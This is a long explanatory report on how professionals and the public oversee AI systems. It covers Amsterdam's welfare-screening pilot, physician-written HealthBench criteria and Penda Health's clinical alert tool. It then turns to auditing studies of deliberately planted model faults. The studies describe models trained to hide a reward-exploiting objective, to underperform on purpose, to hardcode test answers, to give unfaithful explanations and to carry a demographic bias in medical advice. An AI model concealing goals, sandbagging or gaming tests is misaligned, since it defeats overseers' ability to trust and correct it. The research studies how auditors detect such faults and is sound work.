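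Another argument against a veto is that elected politicians should decide whether to screen applicants, because fifteen advisers do not represent every resident, or even all of the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in the city. This is a good argument in principle, but the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. IJmker felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

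*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that many participatory AI projects invite people to improve a design but not to set the agenda. It recommends that participants help set up accountability structures before development or deployment. In Amsterdam, officials and the Participation Council could have agreed in 2021 which results would end the project and who could stop it. Instead, that power lay with Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, who stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The elected council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The Participation Council got the outcome it had requested 20 months earlier, but mainly because of bias. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again, though he left open whether the technology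 might eventually be ready.

By then the Participation Council no longer existed. The City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam* (2024) abolished it after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not indicate any connection with Smart Check. The City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with clearer rights. The city must give the new council timely information and explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time, but it can still go ahead if the council tells it to stop.

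## Professionals and the public in the development of general-purpose models

Amsterdam's Participation Council had to consider one model used for one kind of decision in one city. People who advise the developer of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT must consider uses that nobody can list in advance. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness alone, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). These users have no common employer, union or council to negotiate for them, so the developer chooses whom to consult and about what.

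Developers mostly involve outsiders late, when they have trained a base model on a vast collection of text and want to adjust its behaviour. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Developers also recruit experts for red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed such efforts in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* and classed the raters' role as consultation in every respect. They placed red teaming slightly higher because the experts sometimes discuss their findings with the developer, though the developer still decides what to do about them.

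### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models respond in conversations about health. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped define what it should measure, wrote the grading criteria and checked the automatic grading against their own judgement. Under these criteria, a response might gain points for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and lose points for suggesting an antacid. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. The conversations came from synthetic generation and adversarial testing, so the physicians mainly contributed the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* explains that another model, GPT-4.1,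 grades the responses.

Doctors wrote the conversations for HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, and in about a third of the examples they were looking for weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on it in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, while answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

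More than 260 physicians have now reviewed over 700,000 sample answers for OpenAI, whose researchers turn their comments into further criteria. This influence lasts longer than that of an opinion voiced in a workshop, because OpenAI can apply the same criteria to every new model. HealthBench is also open, so a hospital could run it on a model from any company. The physicians have in effect written down part of how they recognise a bad answer, so others can use it without them.

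However, the criteria cover only failures that somebody thought of, and the reviews are a tiny sample. OpenAI estimates its health traffic at billions of messages a week, so all the answers physicians have reviewed amount to less than a thousandth of one week's messages. That is enough to measure common faults, but a fault that occurs in one answer in a million would be expected less than once among the reviewed answers, even though it would occur about a thousand times in a billion answers. OpenAI also runs automated monitors on live traffic, and reports that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Like the criteria, the monitors are limited to the problems they can flag.

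Recognizing errors is getting harder too. When HealthBench came out, physicians could improve on the answers of older models, but the most advanced models already outscored physicians working alone, according to National Law Review. In OpenAI's 2026 comparison of 3,500 answers, a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians on every quality they assessed and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs. This is good news for patients, and checking an answer is often easier than writing one. But the panel judged the answers by its own knowledge, so the comparison is less likely to reveal errors that most physicians would also make.

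The physicians continue to help detect failures, but only within the samples OpenAI gives them. OpenAI does not describe them as having the power to delay a model's release or withdraw a model. Most of the people who use the answers are patients at home, who would struggle to notice a subtle medical error.

### Clinicians and AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda began using a language model to check its clinicians' work. Its tool, AI Consult, now sends the notes of a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red brings up an alert that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. Clinicians therefore have to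 judge whether the model is right. One clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how clinicians' reactions considerably changed Penda's decision-support tool. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check automatically when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the check now runs whenever the clinician moves on from an important part of the record. Early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical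 histories, so Penda relaxed the standard to fit local practice. Clinicians who saw no alert would wait in case one was coming, so Penda added a green tick. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the advice often arrived too late, and engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

These changes all concerned the instructions to the model, the timing or the display. None of them altered GPT-4o itself.

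Korom and colleagues then compared 57 clinical officers who had the tool with 49 who did not, across 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Based on the paper's figures, roughly 49% of visits in that group had treatment errors, compared with 57% in the other group. But the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and the panel saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, their agreement about whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

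*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether patients did better with AI Consult. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The notes were again better with the tool. The paper reports no sign that the tool harmed anyone and concludes that any benefit to patients was probably modest.

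The most useful part of the trial for oversight is a review of 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Penda had shaped the tool around its clinicians, yet they were apparently not good at deciding when to follow it. Most of their mistakes must have been failures to follow good advice, since little of the advice was bad. The 42 poor alerts are too few to show how well clinicians resisted bad advice.

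The review also left out visits without a red alert. In Korom's study, the panel judged that 33.6% of the visits that ended on green for treatment contained a treatment error. Penda added the green tick so that busy clinicians could move on, but it can reassure them when they should look again.

Penda's way of encouraging use may make such misplaced trust more likely. At first, clinicians with the tool ended almost as many visits on red as those without it. So Penda began telling clinicians how often they did this and how they ranked among colleagues, and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits left on red fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group. Many of the ignored alerts were probably right, but the panel found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended on red for diagnosis. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing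 injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. A clinician who rightly stands by such a decision gets a worse score, much as Allegheny's supervisors had to justify each override.

Penda's clinical leaders can oversee the tool by reviewing what went into the model, what came out and what the clinician finally wrote, for more than 8,000 checks a day. Any employee can report a safety concern. Penda can also run the tool in "shadow mode", which records alerts without showing them, rewrite the model's instructions or switch to another model. Individual clinicians can overrule an alert, press a thumbs-down button and raise problems in surveys and discussions. Penda's leaders and clinicians have more power over their tool than OpenAI's physicians have over ChatGPT, although they had no say in how OpenAI built GPT-4o.

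### The public as a source of rules

Laboratories have also asked ordinary people how a model should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles such as choosing the most respectful answer. In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, it recruited about 1,000 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They voted on proposed principles and could add their own. Anthropic kept the principles with broad support and used them to train a model with reinforcement learning.

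Suresh and colleagues credit the project with including the public in setting goals, but they rate the participants' power as no more than consultation. Participants had no say in whether Anthropic built the model, what other data it used or where it would be deployed. They also could not see what happened to a principle once training began. Anthropic dropped proposals that divided people, such as those on whether a model should put the individual or the common good first. This is a reasonable way to find rules that most people can accept, but it leaves the developer to settle the divisive questions.

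OpenAI has paid outside teams to develop such methods, including online deliberation and interviews, through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. Suresh's team found that many of these projects produced statements of public opinion without explaining how a developer should use them. By contrast, in its own collective alignment project of 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people in different countries with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and revised some passages as a result.

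None of this gives participants a continuing role in oversight. Like any other user, someone who proposed a principle in 2023 and later sees the model break it can't tell whether training failed to instil it, another principle outweighed it or the developer has since removed it. A public document such as the Model Spec makes some failures easier to recognise, because anyone can compare an answer with the published rule, but it doesn't help anyone to stop them.

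### A ceiling on participation

Suresh and colleagues argue that these limits follow from what a general-purpose model is and who builds it. They describe a "participatory ceiling" on how much any community can shape a model meant for nearly every use.

One obstacle to involving professionals and the public is control over general-purpose models. Few organisations have the data and computing power to build them, and most of those are companies that answer to shareholders. These companies bear little legal responsibility for what others do with their products, and a community board with real authority would expose them to public criticism. Publishing a model's weights is of limited help, since only well-resourced institutions can afford to run a very large model.

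The other reason is the model's generality. Participatory design depends on what people know about a particular place and job. The Scandinavian typographers of the 1980s could judge a mock-up because they knew how to lay out a page. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high school teacher asked whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The same teacher could contribute far more to a discussion of an AI tutor for their own classroom.

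HealthBench suggests that a model's generality is less of an obstacle to involving professionals than the developer's control. A general model still answers particular questions, and physicians could say what a good answer to a medical question looks like. In principle, lawyers, teachers or electricians could write criteria for their own fields, though that would be expensive and the developer would choose which fields to pay for. OpenAI's physicians had plenty of context but lacked authority, which a law or a contract could give them without making the model less general.

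### Moving participation closer to the work

Suresh and colleagues propose that most participation take place above the base model, which they call the "foundation". The next layer, the "subfloor", would hold datasets, adapted models, audits and rules for a field such as health care or journalism. Unions, charities, local governments or professional bodies would own it. The top layer, the "surface", is a particular tool in one workplace, where staff and affected people could also decide not to use AI at all.

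One hypothetical case concerns software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A single clinic may not have enough recordings to test how accurately the software transcribes every dialect. Patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and check the model for known dangers, such as errors affecting Black women's maternity care. Each hospital would then add tests for its own patients and decide whether to use the software in consultations.

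Elmqvist and colleagues, who work in the Scandinavian tradition, also concentrate on systems built on top of foundation models. They write that training a foundation model can cost over a billion dollars, a barrier that "no community-based process can realistically overcome". All five of their cases involve systems built on existing models. In one, high school teachers and researchers designed tools that students use to label the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, train a language model on the labels and test it. Students who have argued over whether a sentence is sad should find it easier to see why a model gets one wrong. Such work can also be done on a larger scale. The group cites a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. However, the group chose its own cases to illustrate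 the approach, so they are not evidence of how often it succeeds. It also leaves open the question of how foundation models should be governed.

Penda shows both what an organisation can do at this level and the limits of its influence. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the base model's limitations, including its biases. Penda gave GPT-4o summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of each colour of alert. Even so, safety reports described cases in which it failed to suggest a safer alternative to what the clinician had done, including one where the clinician had used a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Penda could add an example to cover that mistake only after somebody noticed it, and it could not look inside GPT-4o for similar ones.

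Model updates are a further difficulty. Penda's designers made it easy to swap one model for another, which protects them from depending on a single supplier. But they set the boundary between yellow and red alerts mainly through written instructions and examples, which a new model may interpret differently. The alerts could then change despite months of adjustment with clinicians. If a supplier updates the model without notice, a hospital could have this problem without knowing it.

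Shadow mode is a partial remedy. Penda could run a new model silently beside the old one and have clinicians review the visits on which the two disagreed. With 8,000 checks a day, a new model that changed the colour of 1% of them would produce 80 disagreements a day, so a broad shift would soon be obvious. Clinicians who know why they set the thresholds where they did would be well suited to this local validation. The comparison would not reveal faults that both models shared, or behaviour that Penda's ordinary cases never triggered.

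The layered arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible for harm. If an adapted model harms a patient, the blame might lie with the hospital, the professional body that tuned the model or the company that trained it, and Suresh and colleagues regard the question as unresolved. They also warn that a powerful company could use the middle layer to legitimise its own plans, a risk also seen in Amsterdam. The proposal is still sensible because it gives decisions to people who have relevant knowledge and a realistic chance of refusing. To preserve these advantages, users would also need commitments from the developer, such as notice of updates and continued access to the previous version while they test the new one.

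### How often the records show a change

It is surprisingly hard to establish whether participants usually influence the systems they discuss. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, assembled a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, mainly in public, civic and humanitarian settings. A project qualified only if its records described some way for affected people or front-line staff to influence decisions. The atlas lists the stages at which they took part, and a project can count towards several:

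| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The low figures for training and development are consistent with a ceiling, though the atlas collects documented projects and is not a representative sample. The high figure for problem formulation is more surprising, because *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) concluded from earlier literature that experts often keep that decision for themselves. The atlas's figure may be higher because it includes only projects with a documented route to influence. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) found that, in 37 projects, most participation took place while developers were preparing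 data or after they had deployed the system. The projects tended to recruit the system's users or the people who supplied and labelled its data, and many omitted important details about recruitment.

People can take part at a stage without changing anything, and the atlas does not count how many projects altered a system because of what participants said. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, comes closer by examining the public documentation of four urban planning projects, whose participants contributed prompts, image ratings and interviews, among other things. Three of the projects partly documented which contributions led to which changes in the system, and one did not document this at all. Only one specified how it paid participants. The sample is very small, and participants may well have had influence that nobody wrote down. But an outsider could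 not confirm that influence from the records, even though the projects described their participatory methods in detail.

Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger" that would give each complaint or suggestion an identifier and link it to any change it prompted and to a test that can be rerun on later versions. If people at a workshop noticed that an image generator kept leaving wheelchair-accessible paths out of its street designs, for example, the test would be a set of prompts with a scoring guide. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench already work in much the same way. If an organisation adopted the rule allowing it, community representatives could also pause the feature after a failed test, which the HealthBench physicians cannot do. The ledger is so far only a specification, and no public body has used it for long enough to show whether it would honour a request to pause.

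## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

Someone with a model's weights could in principle look directly for behaviour that ordinary cases, such as those at Penda's clinics, never trigger. Measuring how much this adds to careful questioning is hard, because nobody has a list of a commercial model's hidden tendencies to check the findings against. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know the fault, and count how often the auditor finds it with different kinds of evidence. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

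### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

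Some of the evidence came from the model's internals. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, say the techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into components people can label. But internals were apparently not enough, since *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that auditors with sparse autoencoders and other earlier tools had not found the root cause without the model's training data. Training data is a separate kind of evidence from weights, and a hospital that buys a model is unlikely to see either. Only four teams took part in the game, too few to determine how much each kind of evidence contributed.

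An AI agent has since found the root cause without the training data, using a natural language autoencoder, a white-box tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions sometimes include invented details. A reader can catch false claims about the model's input by checking the transcript, but false claims about its processing are harder to catch. Marks's team at least knew the right answer, which nobody does for a model in commercial use.

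Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an addition to a model's weights that makes it describe behaviours it has learned. With the adapter, a copy of Marks's model described 16 of 52 related behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. The adapter also gave a weak signal in a second auditing game, with models trained to underperform on purpose. None of ten earlier methods, some black-box and some white-box, had reliably identified those models. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses mentioned some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that had other faults.

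### AuditBench: 56 models and an AI auditor

Human teams are expensive, and a team can't audit the same model again once it knows the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri's group therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built many more models to test it on. They trained 14 behaviours into separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One copy flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

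The researchers trained each behaviour into four models. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers collected the revealing answers, had another model rewrite them, and trained on the rewritten versions. For one model in each pair, they also trained against the original answers, which made the behaviour harder to extract.

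The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that it was looking for a planted behaviour. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous because someone overseeing a real model would not know which guess to believe or whether there was anything to find.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could use only ordinary chat. It reliably found behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. It drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text from up to 100 openings at a time, which a second AI model writes. A similar tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%, and one that forces the model's answers to begin with chosen words reached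 51.6%. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these three techniques, they did no better than chat.

All three are black-box tools, but a nurse using a hospital's chat window would have none of them. Black-box evidence ranges from a single answer on a ward to thousands of automated probes, and AuditBench's best results come from the automated end of that range.

White-box tools did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger training, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points below chat. One tool, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards honest answers, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false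 leads.

The 58.0% needs some care too. The text-completion tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups are equal in size, its average on the two groups trained on demonstrations must have been

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%.

A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault will readily write another such document when given an empty prompt, but a model whose fault arose by accident would have no such documents to imitate. On the hardest group of models, which had learned the fault from demonstrations and had the stronger training against disclosing it, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

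Some of the faults that auditors missed may have been barely present in the models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, and only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour. However, the success rates above come from the Llama versions, all of which showed the behaviour more strongly than the untrained model in Sheshadri's own tests.

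In other runs, the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. When given an impossible problem, one model writes programs that contain the expected answers to the tests and presents them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder pointed to components related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Agents read summaries that described this but mistook it for a tendency to agree with the user. An experienced programmer might have made better use of the clue about programming contests, though nobody tested this.

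White-box tools may also be catching up. In Shenoy's comparison on AuditBench, an agent with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool, though the baselines differ somewhat from those in the current version of *AuditBench*. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) changed how such an adapter learns, and models described their hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often than with the earlier method. Building an adapter requires the model's weights and a large set of related models with known faults, so this is work for a developer or a specialist auditor.

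### Faithful and unfaithful explanations

A white-box tool in AuditBench might succeed only by leading the agent to a question that the agent could have asked without the tool. To find out what access to a model's internals adds, researchers have to limit the evidence available from outside the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 small language models, each trained to follow its own hidden rule.

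Every model receives ten facts about a case and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule that depends on one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give a faithful explanation, which names the facts the rule uses. The rest learned to give an unfaithful explanation, which confidently cites a different rule based on entirely different facts. For example, one of these models might refuse a request because logging is off but give the user's access to tools as the reason.

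The auditor was again an AI agent. It saw ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers. In some conditions it also saw either the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool. It then predicted the model's answers to 90 other cases. The most useful white-box tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer.

| Evidence given to the auditor | No explanation trained | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
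|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten examples and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When the explanations were faithful, reading them improved the predictions by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for relevance patching. The auditor could therefore use the explanations instead of white-box evidence without predicting less accurately. No agent received both, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding relevance patching to a faithful explanation would have improved the predictions further.

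Adding relevance patching to the examples improved the auditor's predictions by 4.7 points when the explanation was missing and by 3.7 points when it was false. The auditor's predictions were slightly worse with a false explanation than with none. With three examples instead of ten, the advantage of white-box evidence grew to about 10 points.

Most of the other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit, and Zhong's group found a likely reason. A language model has to represent a car's price to process the sentence that contains it, whether or not the price affects its decision. Several tools' scores depended largely on which fact they were measuring and hardly at all on whether the rule used it. Relevance patching was much better at picking out the facts the rule used. But when the rule used four facts, no auditor predicted more than 61% of the answers correctly, compared with about half for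 guessing.

The agents could not choose their own cases, which made false explanations much harder to detect. When an explanation is false, someone who can rerun the case with only the cited fact changed will often find that the fact made no difference. Allegheny's call screeners did something similar when they ran their tool with and without a family member. Domain users can therefore test an explanation without seeing any internals, provided the interface lets them experiment.

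### A limit on what white-box evidence can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much white-box evidence can improve predictions of a model's answers:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | A new case that the auditor has not asked about |
| Y | The model's yes-or-no answer to that case |
| D | The questions and answers the auditor has already seen |
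| V | The model's explanation in words |
| W | The output of a white-box tool |
| I | How much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X |

In words, white-box evidence can improve predictions only to the extent that it contains information about the model's answers that the examples and the explanation lack. The unit of information is the nat. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains about 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely. Suppose that a white-box tool supplies 0.02 nats beyond the other evidence, or about 3% of that. Then

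√(½ × 0.02) = √0.01 = 0.10,

so the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

An auditor could gain that much. Suppose the other evidence leaves yes and no equally likely, and the tool's output moves the probability of yes to 60% in half the cases and to 40% in the rest. The tool then provides almost exactly 0.02 nats of information, and the auditor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. But if the probability of yes was already 90% and the tool moves it to 85% or 95%, the auditor will still predict yes every time, so the tool provides about 0.014 nats without improving accuracy.

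The proof follows the same reasoning. The best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between the probability of yes and one half. New evidence can improve accuracy only by moving that probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far a given amount of information can move it on average.

The bound explains why white-box tools add less when an auditor already has a faithful explanation. It also explains why such an explanation helps an auditor less if they cannot tell that it is faithful, since that doubt leaves more uncertainty for W to reduce. However, the bound applies to the best possible predictor. A real auditor who has misread the examples might gain more from the tool than the bound allows, because the tool presents the same information more clearly.

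For oversight, the more important restriction is that Y is the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. An auditor could predict every recommendation of the pneumonia network without realising that it was dangerous to send asthmatic patients home. Recognising that danger takes medical knowledge, which the formula doesn't include.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

All of these results depend on how the researchers planted the faults. Szablewski's group trained the same three harmless quirks into small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. An activation oracle, a white-box tool in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. This fell to 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original training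 data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

This suggests that many experiments overstate how well white-box tools work. The strongest results also tended to require comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted, and for a real fault there may be no such earlier version.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model, a problem that can work in the other direction. They tested 80 of Pando's models that had learned no explanations. The models' general chat quality had declined, and their step-by-step reasoning had become easy to tell from the original model's. In one example, the damaged model gave no reasons when asked for them, while a retrained version with the same rule did. Some of the failure to give reasons in Pando may therefore be a side effect of training. Among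 Szablewski's models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one simple white-box tool. It is therefore hard to say whether white-box tools would do better or worse on faults that nobody planted.

### Planted bias in medical advice

Wang's group then planted faults that might worry a hospital. They trained versions of a model with 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice medical questions, each with one of three biases: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dose if the patient was Asian. They discarded versions in which the bias was too weak or also affected other patients, which left 163 models.

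The researchers trained the models only on which option to choose, so nothing in the training had taught them to reveal or conceal the bias. When the researchers later asked for step-by-step reasoning, the written reasoning behind answers that followed the bias openly used the patient's race in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%.

An AI auditor knew that a model might be biased and began with ten of the model's answers, three of them about patients in the affected group. It then had up to 15 turns to ask further questions or invent patients, but used only 3.4 on average with black-box evidence. It was best at describing the racial bias and worst at describing the age bias. Across the models, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the written reasoning mentioned the bias.

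Differences between the three biases probably explain much of that figure, since race was both the most openly mentioned and the easiest to find. But with only three biases to compare, something else about race might have made it easier to find. The result still fits well with Pando's, and both suggest that auditors working from outside the model do well when its own words reveal the rule and badly when they don't.

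White-box tools did not reliably help the auditor. All three that the researchers tried helped with race, where the auditor needed them least. For age, steering the model towards honesty made the auditor's descriptions worse. When asked about a patient on valproic acid, one steered model referred to lithium, which the patient was not taking. The auditor suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder, spent one entire run on that theory, and never tested the effect of the patient's age in any run.

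### What a clinician would notice

The weakness of white-box tools in these studies is not evidence that domain users can find hidden behaviour. The auditors that did well without access to the model's internals were AI agents whose only task was to find a fault. AuditBench's agent could send hundreds of prompts, and the clinical auditor, though it asked few questions, could invent a patient to test a suspicion. A clinician using the model has real patients to treat and usually no particular reason to suspect it.

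A clinician using one of Wang's biased models would see its bad advice. A pharmacist who checks doses might notice that one was too low for a particular patient and correct it without thinking about race. Allegheny staff similarly resisted wrong scores without knowing about the software fault. The correction would protect that patient, but the model would still be biased. The biased advice would also be mixed with good advice, because a low dose or an aggressive treatment is sometimes correct.

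A clinician who read the model's reasoning would often see the racial bias. One model recommended the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man on the grounds that genetic differences might affect his metabolism. Such differences do matter for some drugs, so a layperson might well accept this reasoning, but a doctor who knew the drug could tell whether it applied.

Reading the model's reasoning would help much less with detecting age bias. If each biased answer independently had a 9% chance of mentioning age as a reason, a clinician who read the reasoning behind ten of them would have about a 61% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61). Even then, the mention might not look suspicious, since youth is often a good reason to treat a patient more aggressively.

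Ordinary practice never provides an otherwise identical patient of a different age for comparison, so someone would have to tally the advice given to many patients. The planted biases were strong. For age and race, the researchers kept only models that chose the biased option in at least 60% of cases in the affected group and at most 30% of comparable cases outside it. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 40 patients in each group. If the model chose the option 35% of the time in one group and 30% in the other, it would take nearly 1,400 in each. Real patients of different ages also need different treatment, so even a clear difference in the tally might be justified.

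A better method is to write pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's age, sex or race, and compare the model's answers. This doesn't require access to the weights, and clinicians are well placed to judge whether the trait should matter in a given case. But someone must first think to test that trait and have time set aside to do it.

Clinicians could not notice a fault whose trigger never arises in their work. For example, one AuditBench model praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it, and a nurse would not introduce herself as one of them. The AI auditor rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat either, and none of the white-box tools helped. The only tool that helped made the model write the user's messages. Some of these invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test. It then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models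 with milder training against disclosure.

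## Overseeing AI agents that act on their own

Bad advice from a chat model does no harm until a person acts on it, but an AI agent can act by itself because developers have connected its language model to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The agent takes a step, receives the result and chooses the next step, sometimes hundreds of times before anyone looks at what it has done. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) points out that people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

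All three tests are harder to pass when an agent acts on its own. An agent usually leaves a record of its steps, but a sign of a problem in that record doesn't help if nobody reads it. The agent may know more than its user about the task, which makes its mistakes harder to recognise. It may also send an email before the user knows it has written one.

Checking a random sample of an agent's steps is much more likely to catch sustained misconduct than a single bad action. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take two and a half hours. If the person instead checks each step with a probability of 5%, they have a 5% chance of seeing a harmful action that takes one step, but about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of seeing at least part of one that takes 40 steps.

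### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers have more experience with agents than most domain users. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

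Many of these developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split the job into pieces they could test separately. Others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up, and apparently had no say in which model it ran on.

Hardly any of the developers watched the agent work. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that correcting an agent halfway through did not work and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers think the developers could skip monitoring because they delegated small tasks, which an agent finished quickly.

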